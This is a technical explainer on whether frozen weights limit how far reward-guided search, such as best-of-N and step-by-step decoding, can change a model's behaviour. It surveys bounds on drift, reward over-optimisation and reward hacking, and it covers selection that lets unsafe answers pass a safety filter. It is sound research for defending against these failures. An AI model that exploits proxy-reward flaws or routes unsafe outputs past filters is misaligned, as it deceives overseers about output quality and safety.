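# Whether freezing a model's weights limits how far reward-guided search can change its behaviour

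## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Reward-guided search is a family of methods for getting better outputs from a trained AI model. A program gives each candidate output a score, called the reward, and the search keeps the candidates that score well or steers the model towards them. Some of these methods change the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training that determine how the model responds to an input. Others leave the weights frozen and search over samples the model has already produced, the text placed before a user's question, the random noise from which an image generator starts, or the notes an AI agent keeps. Researchers often call the second kind inference-time alignment, which *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) describes as using a reward signal to select or steer responses without updating the model's weights.

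Freezing the weights saves the compute needed for training, and it is often the only option for someone who rents access to a model. Many researchers also think it is safer. Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*, keep a fast image generator frozen because they suspect that changing its parameters destroys knowledge from its original training. *SwiftExplorer* (2026), also about image generators, rates methods that skip training as less prone to severe reward hacking (the exploitation of flaws in the score), though they still reduce the variety of the images. Singh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *CoDe*, write that their sampling method avoids the reward hacking typical of learning-based approaches.

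Such remarks rest on the argument that a frozen model can only produce what it has already learned to produce, so a search cannot change its behaviour much. This sounds almost self-evident, but whether it is right depends on what "learned to produce" means.

### From weights to probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given an input x, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampler draws one, adds it to the text, and the model computes again. The probability of a whole output y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

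π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 thus has probability 0.18, the product of the three. This product shrinks quickly as answers get longer. A hundred-token answer in which every token had probability 0.5 has a probability below 10⁻³⁰, yet it may be an ordinary answer. Calling an output improbable therefore means little without a comparison to other outputs.

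The usual baseline is the reference distribution, meaning the probabilities the frozen model gives to outputs under its ordinary input, before any search. Ordinary input is the user's question and any standing instructions that normally accompany it.

### Rewards, and how maximising them goes wrong

The score often comes from a reward model, a second network that takes an input and an output and returns a number. Developers train it on comparisons in which people pick the better of two answers to the same question. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard set-up, in which the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead for a gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit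 the choices people made. Other rewards come from a language model acting as judge or from a checker such as a suite of software tests.

All of these are proxy rewards, imperfect scores that the search maximises in place of the true reward, which is the quality people want. Experimenters can only approximate the true reward, for instance with a known correct answer or a more careful judge. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple example of how the two can diverge. Annotators prefer detailed answers because the terse ones leave out important qualifications. The reward model learns to favour length, so optimisation produces needlessly long answers that score well.

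Wang and colleagues attribute the general problem to the limited coverage of the training comparisons. A high score goes with real quality on the kinds of output those comparisons contained, but strong optimisation pushes towards outputs that were rare or absent there, where the score follows superficial features. Search is also inherently biased towards the proxy's mistakes, because the top scorer among many outputs is likely to be one that the proxy overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

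Over-optimisation means raising the proxy reward so far that the true reward falls. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example with five possible outputs. One has a true reward of only 0.10 but a perfect proxy reward of 1.00, and the model initially produces it one time in two hundred. As Wahi shifts probability towards outputs with high proxy rewards, the average proxy reward rises throughout. The average true reward first climbs from 0.31 to about 0.67, because the shift mostly favours outputs that are better, then drops to about 0.40 as the overrated ones become more common.

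Some proxies don't produce this curve. If the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, it ranks outputs perfectly and no amount of search does harm. Under Khalaf and colleagues' assumptions, the true reward can also rise steadily with more search, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) defines reward hacking as behaviour that exploits a flaw in the proxy reward to raise it while lowering the true reward. A milder, related behaviour raises the proxy reward without changing the true reward. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that passed an automatic judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

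### The argument in premises

With these terms in place, the case for expecting little trouble from a frozen model runs as follows.

1. The weights fix a probability distribution over outputs.
2. Search on a frozen model either selects among outputs drawn from that distribution or conditions it, meaning that it supplies an input which makes some outputs likelier.
3. So whatever the search returns was already reasonably probable under the model.
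4. Reward models err most on unfamiliar outputs, the kind that the model rarely produces and that the training comparisons rarely contained.
5. So the search stays where the proxy is roughly right, and both drift and over-optimisation remain limited.

The argument is reasonable, and best-of-N fits it well. Best-of-N draws N outputs from the model and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, so the search has no influence on how the model produces each output. Fine-tuning can also fail in the ways that make people wary of changing weights. When Shin and colleagues applied a standard reinforcement-learning method to an image generator, the target reward rose, but fidelity to the prompt and variety fell substantially. However, the argument often comes with a second idea, that methods which avoid gradients are gentler, and the two need to be separated first.

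### Gradients and weights are separate matters

A gradient is a list of derivatives, one for each adjustable number, that give how much the score would change if that number moved slightly. A gradient-free search uses only the scores of the candidates it tries. Whether a method uses gradients is independent of whether it changes weights, and all four combinations exist.

| | Weights change | Weights frozen |
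|---|---|---|
| **Gradients** | Ordinary fine-tuning | Suffix optimisation |
| **Scores only** | Evolution strategies on the weights | Best-of-N |

Ordinary fine-tuning computes how the objective depends on each weight and adjusts the weights accordingly. One common version, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

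Evolution strategies achieve the same result by trial and error, without computing derivatives. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) make 30 copies of a language model, add different random noise to every weight in each copy, and score the copies. They then add the noise patterns back into the original model, each weighted by how well its copy did, which changes every weight. On an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, this raised the accuracy of a model with three billion weights from 10.0% to 60.5%, compared with 32.5% for the best GRPO run.

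Suffix optimisation changes the text rather than the model. The searcher appends a string of tokens to a request and uses gradients to find replacement tokens that make a wanted response more likely. *Align-Pro* (Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) lists AutoPrompt among the early methods that generated prompts with gradients. Gradients also have benign uses during generation. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) follows a reward model's gradients at the points in a text where the language model is most uncertain.

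Best-of-N needs neither derivatives nor new weights. Essentially the same procedure can also search over weights, which shows how little the procedure depends on what it searches. *Neural Thickets* (2026) describes RandOpt, a training method that tries random changes to a model's weights and keeps the best, as essentially best-of-N in weight space.

Treating gradient-free optimisation and frozen weights as the same property leads to misplaced credit. Qiu and colleagues report that evolution strategies show less reward hacking than reinforcement learning, and they attribute this to optimising a distribution of solutions instead of a single one. If they are right, this supports a gradient-free method but has no bearing on frozen weights.

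Gradient-free methods can still make large changes to a model. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) measured weight changes about 1,000 times as large as GRPO's over the same number of updates, along with a steady loss of earlier skills. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dispute the link between the weight changes and the forgetting. They find that most of the movement contributes little to what the model does, that held-out abilities largely survive under suitable settings, and that overfitting to small training sets better explains the forgetting. If a large change in weights can leave behaviour mostly intact, distance in weights is a poor measure of distance in behaviour, and one should hesitate to conclude anything about a model's behaviour from the fact that its weights are frozen.

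### Measuring drift

Behavioural drift is how far the distribution of outputs after search differs from the reference distribution. The natural measure for a single output is the density ratio, which is the output's probability after search divided by its probability in the reference distribution. The standard measure for the whole distribution is the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the outputs produced after search. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.

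Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use an example small enough to do by hand. A model answers A or B with probability 0.5 each, and the reward prefers B. The search draws two answers and returns B if it has one. A survives only when both draws are A, which happens a quarter of the time, so the new probabilities are 0.25 and 0.75. The density ratios are 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for A and 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 for B, and

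KL = 0.25 × ln 0.5 + 0.75 × ln 1.5 = −0.173 + 0.304 = 0.131 nats.

As the number of draws grows, the probability of B approaches 1 and the KL divergence approaches ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The divergence can never exceed that, because B's probability started at one half and can at most double. If B instead starts at 0.01, a probability of 1 gives a density ratio of 100 and a KL divergence of ln 100, about 4.6 nats. The limit depends on how rare the favoured output was initially, and long texts can be very rare.

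KL divergence counts every shift in probability, important or not, which matters when interpreting the experiments. A model that always returned its most probable wording of a correct answer would be many nats from its reference distribution without any change a user would mind.

A small KL divergence is nonetheless reassuring. Beirami and colleagues take it to imply that the reference model's capabilities largely survive, and Wahi derives a limit on how much worse the proxy can get. If the proxy's error varies across outputs within a range of width M, the average error cannot change by more than M × √(KL/2). At 0.131 nats that limit is about a quarter of M. At 2 nats it equals M, which is the most the average error could change anyway, so the guarantee is useful only for small drifts.

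The optimisation settings limit the drift, whether or not the weights are frozen. Beirami and colleagues and Shin and colleagues both start from an objective that trades expected reward against KL divergence at a rate α. The optimal distribution multiplies each output's reference probability by e^(r/α), where r is its reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty aims at this distribution. Shin and colleagues prove that a frozen generator whose output depends only on its starting noise reaches the same distribution if the noise comes from a suitably reweighted source. With rewards between 0 and 1, α limits every density ratio to at most e^(1/α), which is 7.4 when α is 0.5 and about 22,000 when α is 0.1. In best-of-N, N sets the limit, since the KL divergence is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N.

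The remaining premise is that reward models err most on unfamiliar outputs. This may often be true, but it isn't guaranteed. In a variant of Wahi's five-output example, the proxy's largest error is on the most common output, a worthless answer that the model gives half the time and the proxy scores at 0.90. Wahi then optimises for that proxy using a crude stand-in for prompting, which can move probability only along one fixed axis and by a limited amount. The average true reward falls from 0.31 to 0.04. On Wahi's figures, the common output rises from 50% to about 92%, so no output becomes even twice as likely as before, and the total shift is about 0.44 nats.

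A larger drift from the original model can even do less harm than a smaller one. In another of Wahi's constructions, a shift of 0.280 nats moves probability away from the output that the proxy overrates, while a shift of 0.013 nats moves it towards that output. These calculations show that small drift does not guarantee little over-optimisation, but they use invented distributions rather than a language model, and they leave open how often real reward models go wrong so near the original model.

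### Two meanings of "the learned distribution"

A more serious problem is the inference from frozen weights to probable outputs. "The distribution the model learned" can mean either the reference distribution, over outputs with the input held at its ordinary value, or the reachable set, which contains every output the frozen model can produce from some allowed input.

A prompt can greatly change the probability of a model's output without changing any weights. Suppose someone draws forty random digits and asks a competent model to repeat them. It will do so nearly every time. If they instead ask the model about tomorrow's weather, the probability that it replies with exactly those digits is at most 10⁻⁴⁰, averaged over all the strings they could have drawn, because there are 10⁴⁰ such strings and their probabilities sum to at most one. Asking for the digits therefore raises their probability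 by a factor of about 10⁴⁰, a drift of some 92 nats, yet nobody would find this alarming.

Wahi points out that the final step of a language model's calculation gives every allowed token a probability above zero, so every finite text is possible under every input. The claim that the output was possible all along is therefore true of any finite text, so it doesn't help the argument. The reachable set is a useful idea only if "produce" means produce with a probability high enough to matter in practice.

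Trivedi and colleagues write down what a search over prompts does to a frozen model. Let π_F(y | x′) be the model's probability of output y given prompt x′, and let ρ(x′ | x) be the probability that a prompter, the program that rewrites prompts, replaces the user's prompt x with x′. The combined system then gives y the probability

π̃(y | x) = Σ π_F(y | x′) ρ(x′ | x), summed over all prompts x′.

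Freezing the weights holds π_F still. It places no restriction on ρ.

If two different distributions of prompts are fed through the same frozen model π_F, the data-processing inequality, a standard result of information theory, implies that the output distributions cannot be further apart in KL divergence than the prompt distributions were. So a search that keeps to prompts much like the ordinary ones will get outputs much like the ordinary ones. But if the search settles on one string that ordinary users would almost never type, the divergence between the prompt distributions is very large, and the inequality allows a very large change in the outputs, though it doesn't guarantee one. The length of an edit doesn't determine the size of the change either. Wahi notes that a one-line instruction can change behaviour substantially while a long addition may do little.

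The argument depends on the reference distribution, which is the distribution of the model's outputs under its ordinary input. Its claim about drift concerns distance from ordinary behaviour, and its claim about reward errors assumes outputs like those in the comparisons developers trained the reward model on. Freezing the weights fixes only the function from inputs to outputs, so the distribution can still change if the input does. This is harmless when a search selects among outputs drawn under the ordinary input. But when the search chooses the input, "probable under the model" means probable given an input that the search picked because it makes that output probable.

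The following eight cases are arranged by what the search acts on: finished outputs, partial outputs, image noise, short prompts, input vectors, adversarial suffixes, system prompts, and an agent's own memory and code. In the first case, the model still receives its ordinary input.

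## Choosing the best of N samples

The argument from frozen weights is strongest for best-of-N, because the model receives the user's question as usual and the search can only discard N − 1 of the N complete answers.

### How much selection can change

Best-of-N can choose an answer only if it is among the N samples. If the model produces an answer with probability p in a single sample, the chance that the answer appears at least once in N samples is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is never more than Np. Best-of-N therefore multiplies the probability of any answer by at most N. The same limit applies to a kind of behaviour, such as insulting the user, if p is the total probability of all answers that display it.

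If a behaviour appears in one ordinary answer in a million, choosing the best of N = 64 samples can raise its frequency to at most 64 in a million, or about one in 15,600. With N = 10,000, the limit is one in a hundred. These limits hold for every possible reward, even one designed to find this behaviour. Making the behaviour common would take something like a million samples for each question.

Beirami and colleagues derive the exact probabilities, which also reveal which outputs gain. Suppose no two outputs have the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that one draw scores no higher than output y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. All N draws score no higher than y with probability F(y)^N, and all of them score strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)^N. Output y wins in the first event but not in the second, so its probability after selection is

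π_N(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N.

The difference F(y) − F⁻(y) is y's original probability. With a = F(y) and b = F⁻(y), aᴺ − bᴺ equals (a − b) times a sum of N products, each at most 1. Choosing the best of N samples therefore multiplies y's probability by at most N, as before.

When each individual answer is improbable, as with long texts, choosing the best of N samples makes an answer that outscores a fraction u of all draws about N × u^(N−1) times as likely as it would be in a single draw. For N = 64, this factor is 64 at the top of the ranking, 34 at the 99th percentile, 0.08 at the 90th, and practically zero at the median. Only the top 6.4% of answers become more likely.

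Over the winning answers, the average of ln u is −1/N. Averaging the logarithm of the density ratio then gives

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

For N = 64 the formula gives 3.17 nats, and for N = 1,000 it gives 5.91. Beyond the first few draws, each tenfold increase in N adds only about 2.3 nats.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In their coin-toss example, with two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds 0.693 nats, so at N = 1,000 the formula gives more than eight times the true value.

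A proof in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows why. Slightly simplified, the proof replaces each draw with a random position in the ranking, between 0 and 1. Taking the highest of N positions produces a divergence of exactly ln N − (N − 1)/N. A fixed rule then converts the winning position into the output that occupies that stretch of the ranking. By the data-processing inequality, applying the same rule to two distributions cannot increase the divergence between them, so the divergence between outputs is at most the divergence between positions. It is smaller when one output occupies a wide stretch, as each side of the coin does, because the conversion loses information about where in the stretch the winner fell.

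The correction is usually small for language models. Beirami and colleagues show that it is at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely output. If no output has a probability above one in a million, the formula is accurate to within 0.01 nats for N = 64.

### From rare outputs to expected cost

Limiting density ratios is valuable because it also limits harm that nobody has measured. Jessica Taylor developed this idea in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* (2016). A quantilizer ranks the options in a trusted base distribution by score, then picks at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the best. Each option in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the probability of every other option drops to zero.

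Now suppose that every option y has a hidden cost c(y), which is never negative and which the designer cannot observe. Since no option's probability grew by more than 1/q,

expected cost after selection ≤ (1/q) × expected cost before selection.

The designer doesn't need to know what the cost is. If ordinary behaviour has an average cost of 0.001 and q is 1/64, the quantilizer's average cost is at most 0.064. Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee against every such cost achieves a higher expected score. The inequality also holds for best-of-N, with N in place of 1/q, but best-of-N ranks slightly lower on the proxy under the same limit. At N = 64, its winner is on average at the 98.5th percentile of the proxy ranking, compared with the 99.2nd for a quantilizer with q = 1/64.

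The guarantee is much stronger for rare disasters than for common faults. If a behaviour's original probability is above 1/N, multiplying it by N gives a number above 1, which rules nothing out. Suppose 6.4% of a model's answers share a fault, and the reward model scores those answers above all others. Best-of-64 then returns a faulty answer 98.5% of the time. Wahi's limit on how much worse a proxy can get also becomes uninformative early, at 2 nats, which the formula reaches at about N = 20.

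### Over-optimisation within the limit

Gao, Schulman and Hilton mapped what happens in practice in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). People's judgements are too expensive to collect at every level of optimisation, so they let one large reward model stand in for the true reward and trained smaller proxies on its verdicts. For best-of-N, the change in true reward followed a simple curve,

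gain = d × (a − b × d), where d = √KL,

with a and b fitted to each proxy. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning, which does change the weights, produced a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula.

Mroueh explains why the square root appears. If extreme rewards under the original model are no more common than in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, no method can raise the average proxy reward by more than σ × √(2 × KL). For best-of-N, this limit is 2.5σ at N = 64 and 3.4σ at N = 1,000, so large amounts of extra sampling produce modest gains even on the proxy.

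Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, account for the fall in true reward with three quantities. Regret is how far the true reward after search falls short of what some better distribution of answers would earn. Reward-model error, ε, is the root-mean-square difference between proxy and true reward over the model's ordinary answers. Coverage, C, is the average density ratio between the better distribution and the reference distribution, taken over the better distribution's answers, so it is a large number when good answers are rare. With rewards between 0 and 1 and enough draws for the coverage, their result is, up to constant factors,

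regret ≤ C × ln(1/ε)/N + √N × ε.

The coverage part shrinks as N grows, because more draws make it more likely that a good answer is among them. The error part grows, because selection can make an answer up to N times as likely, the same limit that made best-of-N look safe. Within that limit, the mean squared error among the chosen answers can be up to N times what it was before selection, so the typical error can be up to √N times as large. An error of 0.05 on ordinary answers could become 0.4 at N = 64 and 1, the whole range of the reward, at N = 400.

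Huang and colleagues prove that losses of roughly this size do occur in constructed cases. To see why, suppose one answer in a thousand is worthless, but the reward model gives it the top score and scores every other answer correctly. The reward model's root-mean-square error is only about 0.03, yet best-of-1,000 returns the worthless answer 63% of the time.

Their experiments had language models answer maths and chemistry questions, with correctness as the true reward. They generated about 20,000 answers to each question and drew from that pool to simulate different values of N. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, they compared best-of-8,192 with a single draw from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft language model. With a reward model of 1.4 billion weights, accuracy fell by 5.6% relative to the single draw. It rose by 4.1% with a reward model of 2 billion weights, 12.1% with 3 billion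 and 13.1% with 7 billion.

All four comparisons used the same language model, number of draws and limit on drift (about 8 nats). Only the reward model differed, and it determined whether 8,192 draws gave better or worse results than one. The outcome also depends on the task, since on MATH, a harder set of problems, even the smallest reward model showed no loss at N = 8,192 (a change of +3.3%, within the margin of error).

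### Whether the fall is inevitable

Khalaf and colleagues prove that the average true reward has at most one turning point as a setting such as N in best-of-N increases. The theorem covers methods in which increasing the setting steadily shifts probability towards outputs with higher proxy scores. The true reward could therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. So the theorem does not show that an eventual decline is inevitable, although they call it that.

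The theorem is also stated too generally, for any bounded true reward. If answers alternated between good and bad in several bands near the top of the proxy ranking, the average true reward would change direction several times as N grew, because the selected answer would move from band to band. For best-of-N, the conclusion holds when true quality changes direction at most once along the ranking. This includes the usual concern, a proxy that tracks quality over most of its range and fails at the top.

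Khalaf and colleagues ran experiments with 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, scored by small proxies that they had trained on the output of a larger reward model. With some proxies, the true reward rose and then fell as N increased, but with others it fell from the start, so the best policy was not to search at all.

A reward model's errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that with such errors, some distributions of outputs get an arbitrarily high proxy reward at a tiny KL divergence from the original model while being no better than it.

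If the proxy overrates an output by more than t with probability 1/t², outputs overrated by more than a million have a combined probability of 10⁻¹². These outputs are overrated by two million on average, so raising their combined probability to one in a thousand increases the average proxy reward by about 2,000. The KL divergence is only about 0.001 × ln(10⁹), or 0.02 nats. The other 99.9% of outputs are distributed as before, so the true reward barely changes. Choosing more extreme outputs can make the proxy gain arbitrarily large while the divergence shrinks towards zero. In this case, a high proxy reward with a small KL divergence is not evidence of improvement.

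Best-of-N would need at least a billion draws to make this move, because the move requires a density ratio of 10⁹. A limit on density ratios can therefore block a change that a limit on KL divergence allows. Heavy tails still harm best-of-N in a milder way. If the reward's errors are independent of true quality and have a much heavier tail, the winner among very many draws is the answer whose quality the reward most overestimates, and its expected quality falls back to that of a single draw. Kwa and colleagues found that the errors of existing reward models were consistent with light tails, so for now this is mainly a concern for rewards that people may use later.

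### Remedies

In plain best-of-N, the number of draws controls both how many good answers are available and how strongly the search optimises the proxy. Several methods control these separately. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a rule that draws N answers and picks one at random, weighting each by e^(r/λ), where r is its reward. A very small λ reproduces best-of-N, and a very large one amounts to a single draw. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the rule can't raise any output's probability by more than a factor of e^(1/λ), however many answers the model writes.

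Khalaf and colleagues tested this rule on 60,000 answers to one prompt, using a proxy they had made misleading only for its top 5%. With about 50 or more draws, the softened choice with a well-chosen λ gave roughly 10% more true reward than best-of-N. HedgeTune, their method for choosing the setting, looks for the point at which more optimisation stops raising the true reward, which requires a sample of true rewards or scores from a better judge.

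Huang and colleagues propose a related rule that ignores answers below a threshold score and weights the rest in proportion to how far they exceed it. A separate parameter limits the density ratio, so drawing more samples cannot lower the guaranteed performance below a fixed level. They prove that in the worst case no method with the same access can do substantially better. On GSM8K with the weakest reward model, their rule gained 0.9%, about the size of the margin of error, while best-of-N lost 5.6%. With the strongest reward model, their rule gained 12.4%, slightly less than best-of-N. Many of the differences in their experiments were not statistically significant.

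Limits of this kind treat all unusual answers alike, including unusually good ones. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead penalise individual answers that look unfamiliar to the reward model. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The method subtracts a penalty from the reward when the network predicts badly, because the answer is then probably unlike those in the network's training data. The table gives the accuracy of a Llama model with 3 billion weights. Yu and colleagues trained the network only on GSM8K questions, so its training data included nothing from the other two tasks.

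| Task | Best-of-N at its peak | Best-of-N, N = 512 | Reward and penalty, N = 512 | Penalty only, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The advertised 15.5% improvement over best-of-N on GSM8K compares the new method's peak with best-of-N's result at N = 512. When both use N = 512, the difference is 9.6 percentage points, a relative improvement of about 13%.

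Of the best-of-N results, those on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult and mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks, count most against the argument from frozen weights. All 512 candidate answers were ordinary samples from the frozen model, and the drift was at most 5.2 nats, yet selection alone reduced accuracy from 17.3% to 1.7%. Ignoring the reward model worked much better than following it. Penalising unfamiliar outputs helped, which is consistent with the premise that reward models err on them. But restricting the search to the model's own samples did not keep it away from such outputs, because a few hundred samples contained enough of them to cause this drop in accuracy.

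Part of the benefit seems to come from formatting. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the answer that the reward model ranked first among 1,000 was long, wrong and did not follow the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. On another problem, the penalty raised a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) combines ratings from four language models to choose among candidates. Each model rates a candidate by the probability it assigns to the text, and the method learns a weight for each model's rating from 200 problems with known answers. A weight can be negative, so a model whose ratings are reliably wrong can still help identify good candidates. On GSM8K, picking the candidate with the highest combined score beat the strongest best-of-N baseline by 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points for three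 of the four models that generated candidates. For the strongest generator, Phi-3.5-mini, the method scored 0.2 points below the baseline.

Such calibration, like HedgeTune's, adds information about the true reward that the proxy lacks. That information is easy to get for school maths but much harder to get for open-ended advice, where people use a proxy because they have no answer key.

### Adding a safety filter

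A common precaution is to discard answers that a safety model flags and return the highest-scoring answer that remains. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study the unsafe answers that the filter misses. If the reward model tends to score these above the safe ones, drawing more samples makes an unsafe answer more likely to be returned.

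They show that the limit of Np can be almost tight. Suppose 1% of draws are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe answer. The chance of returning one is then 63% at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500. This can happen even when the filter and the reward model both have very small average errors, because rare mistakes barely affect the average, but the search selects for them.

The effect was much weaker in real models. Wachi and colleagues took 714 prompts from three collections designed to elicit harmful answers and drew 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. They filtered the responses with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, and used a separate classifier's labels to determine which were unsafe. The share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256 with the Beaver reward model, but fell to 6.8% with another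 reward model, Skywork.

The responses and the filter's decisions were identical in the two comparisons, so the difference came from the ranking. At N = 256, unsafe answers returned because no safe one had passed the filter made up only 1.6% of all returned answers. Most of the other unsafe answers were returned because they outscored a safe one, and these made up 11.7% of returned answers with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. Wachi and colleagues also tried a rule that limits density ratios among the answers that pass. It kept the unsafe rate closer to the starting level under Beaver, but under Skywork the rate was 8.7%, worse than with plain selection, because the rule also limited how much a good ranking could help.

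### What the limit covers

In all of these results, p is the probability of a behaviour under the input the model received, and every draw uses that same input. If the input varies between draws, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is at most the sum of its probabilities on each draw. If a behaviour has a one-in-a-million probability under ordinary wording, the chance of seeing it in 64 draws is less than one in 15,000. If different wording raises that probability to one half, a single draw is far more likely to produce the behaviour than all 64 draws under ordinary wording, so repeated attempts at a refused request with altered wording need separate treatment.

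The limit also assumes that the search chooses only among complete answers. Wachi and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that select partway through an answer, since each choice then affects what the model writes next. A search that picks the best of N continuations after every block of text can apply the factor of N again at each block.

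## Choosing step by step during generation

Reward-guided decoding applies the reward while the model is still writing. A program compares several continuations of an unfinished answer and keeps one, and the model continues from there. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of methods that learn from rewards, distinguishes guidance at every token from guidance at longer steps, such as a segment of text or a step of reasoning. In both, the weights and the user's question stay fixed, but each choice affects what the model writes next.

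### Scoring unfinished text

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, describe a blockwise version of best-of-N, with K for the number of candidates:

1. The model samples K continuations of the text so far, each M tokens long.
2. A scorer rates each continuation.
3. The program appends the best one to the text and discards the others.
4. The process repeats until the chosen block ends the answer.

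The scorer has to rate unfinished text. Ideally, it rates a partial answer by its value, which is the average reward of the complete answers the frozen model would generate from that point. If 30% of the completions would earn a reward of 1 and the rest 0, the value is 0.3. Mudgal and colleagues train a separate network to predict this average.

Token-level guidance makes a choice at every token. In the method of Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, the program takes the k tokens that the model considers most probable, typically 10 or 40, and gives each candidate v the score

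s(v) = LM(v | text so far) + w × r(text so far + v).

LM is the frozen model's score for the token, such as its log-probability, r is the reward for the text with that token added, and w sets how much the reward counts. The program appends the token with the highest total score, s. With w = 0, this is ordinary decoding that always takes the most probable token. A randomised version draws a token with probability proportional to e^(s/τ), where a larger τ makes the choice more random.

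### How the limits multiply

The best-of-N limit now applies to each block, so a choice among K candidates makes any block at most K times as likely. These factors multiply, and after B blocks the density ratio of the whole answer can reach K^B. Logarithms of ratios add, which gives

KL ≤ B × (ln K − (K − 1)/K).

For a 256-token answer with K = 4, we can compare choosing once at the end with choosing after each of 32 blocks of 8 tokens.

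| | Four complete answers | Four candidates for each of 32 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Texts scored | 4 | 128 |
| Limit on KL divergence | 0.64 nats | 20.4 nats |
| Limit on density ratio | 4 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

The model generates the same amount of text in both cases. Ordinary best-of-N would have to sample nearly two billion complete answers to have a KL limit of 20.4 nats.

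Beirami and colleagues prove the blockwise bound in an appendix. When answers vary in length, the multiplier is the average number of blocks in the answers the search produces, not in those the model would have written alone. A reward that favours long answers therefore loosens the limit on the drift it can cause.

The guarantee about hidden harms weakens the most. With a factor of 1.8 × 10¹⁹ instead of N, it no longer rules anything out, even for a one-in-a-million behaviour.

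These are upper limits, but a simple example gets a good part of the way to them. Suppose each block has a one-half probability of containing flattery, whatever came before, and the scorer rates flattery higher. The model alone would produce flattery in all 32 blocks about once in 4.3 billion answers. Choosing the best of four complete answers raises that to at most about one in a billion. With blockwise selection, a block lacks flattery only if all four candidates lack it, so each block contains flattery with probability 15/16, and all 32 blocks contain it in 12.7% of answers. The average number of blocks containing flattery is 16 for the model alone, about 19 for the best of four complete answers and 30 for blockwise selection. The drift under blockwise selection is 14.7 nats.

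The bound can also be very loose. If the model is nearly certain of the next few words, the four candidates are often identical, so choosing among them has no effect. This is more common with short blocks, and most common with single tokens.

### The case for choosing early

Compounding is also the reason to use these methods. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) notes that a desirable distribution may differ from the model's by a factor of 2 at each of H steps, and so by 2^H overall. Sampling complete answers until one is suitable could then take a number of attempts that grows exponentially with H, while guidance at each step needs only a few candidates at a time.

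A search can also use this efficiency to change the model's behaviour by the same amount with less computation. When Mudgal and colleagues rewarded a small Google model only for writing long replies, blockwise selection with K = 6 gave about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50. Beirami and colleagues estimate that blockwise selection generally cuts computation about tenfold.

The KL figures behind this comparison are upper bounds, not measurements. Best-of-50 has a bound of 2.9 nats and each best-of-6 block adds 0.96, so the two match at about three blocks per answer, which implies short searches. Mudgal and colleagues kept to drifts below 10 nats because models show marked signs of overfitting beyond that. The 32-block example has a bound twice the 10-nat limit, so the reported savings are weak evidence about it.

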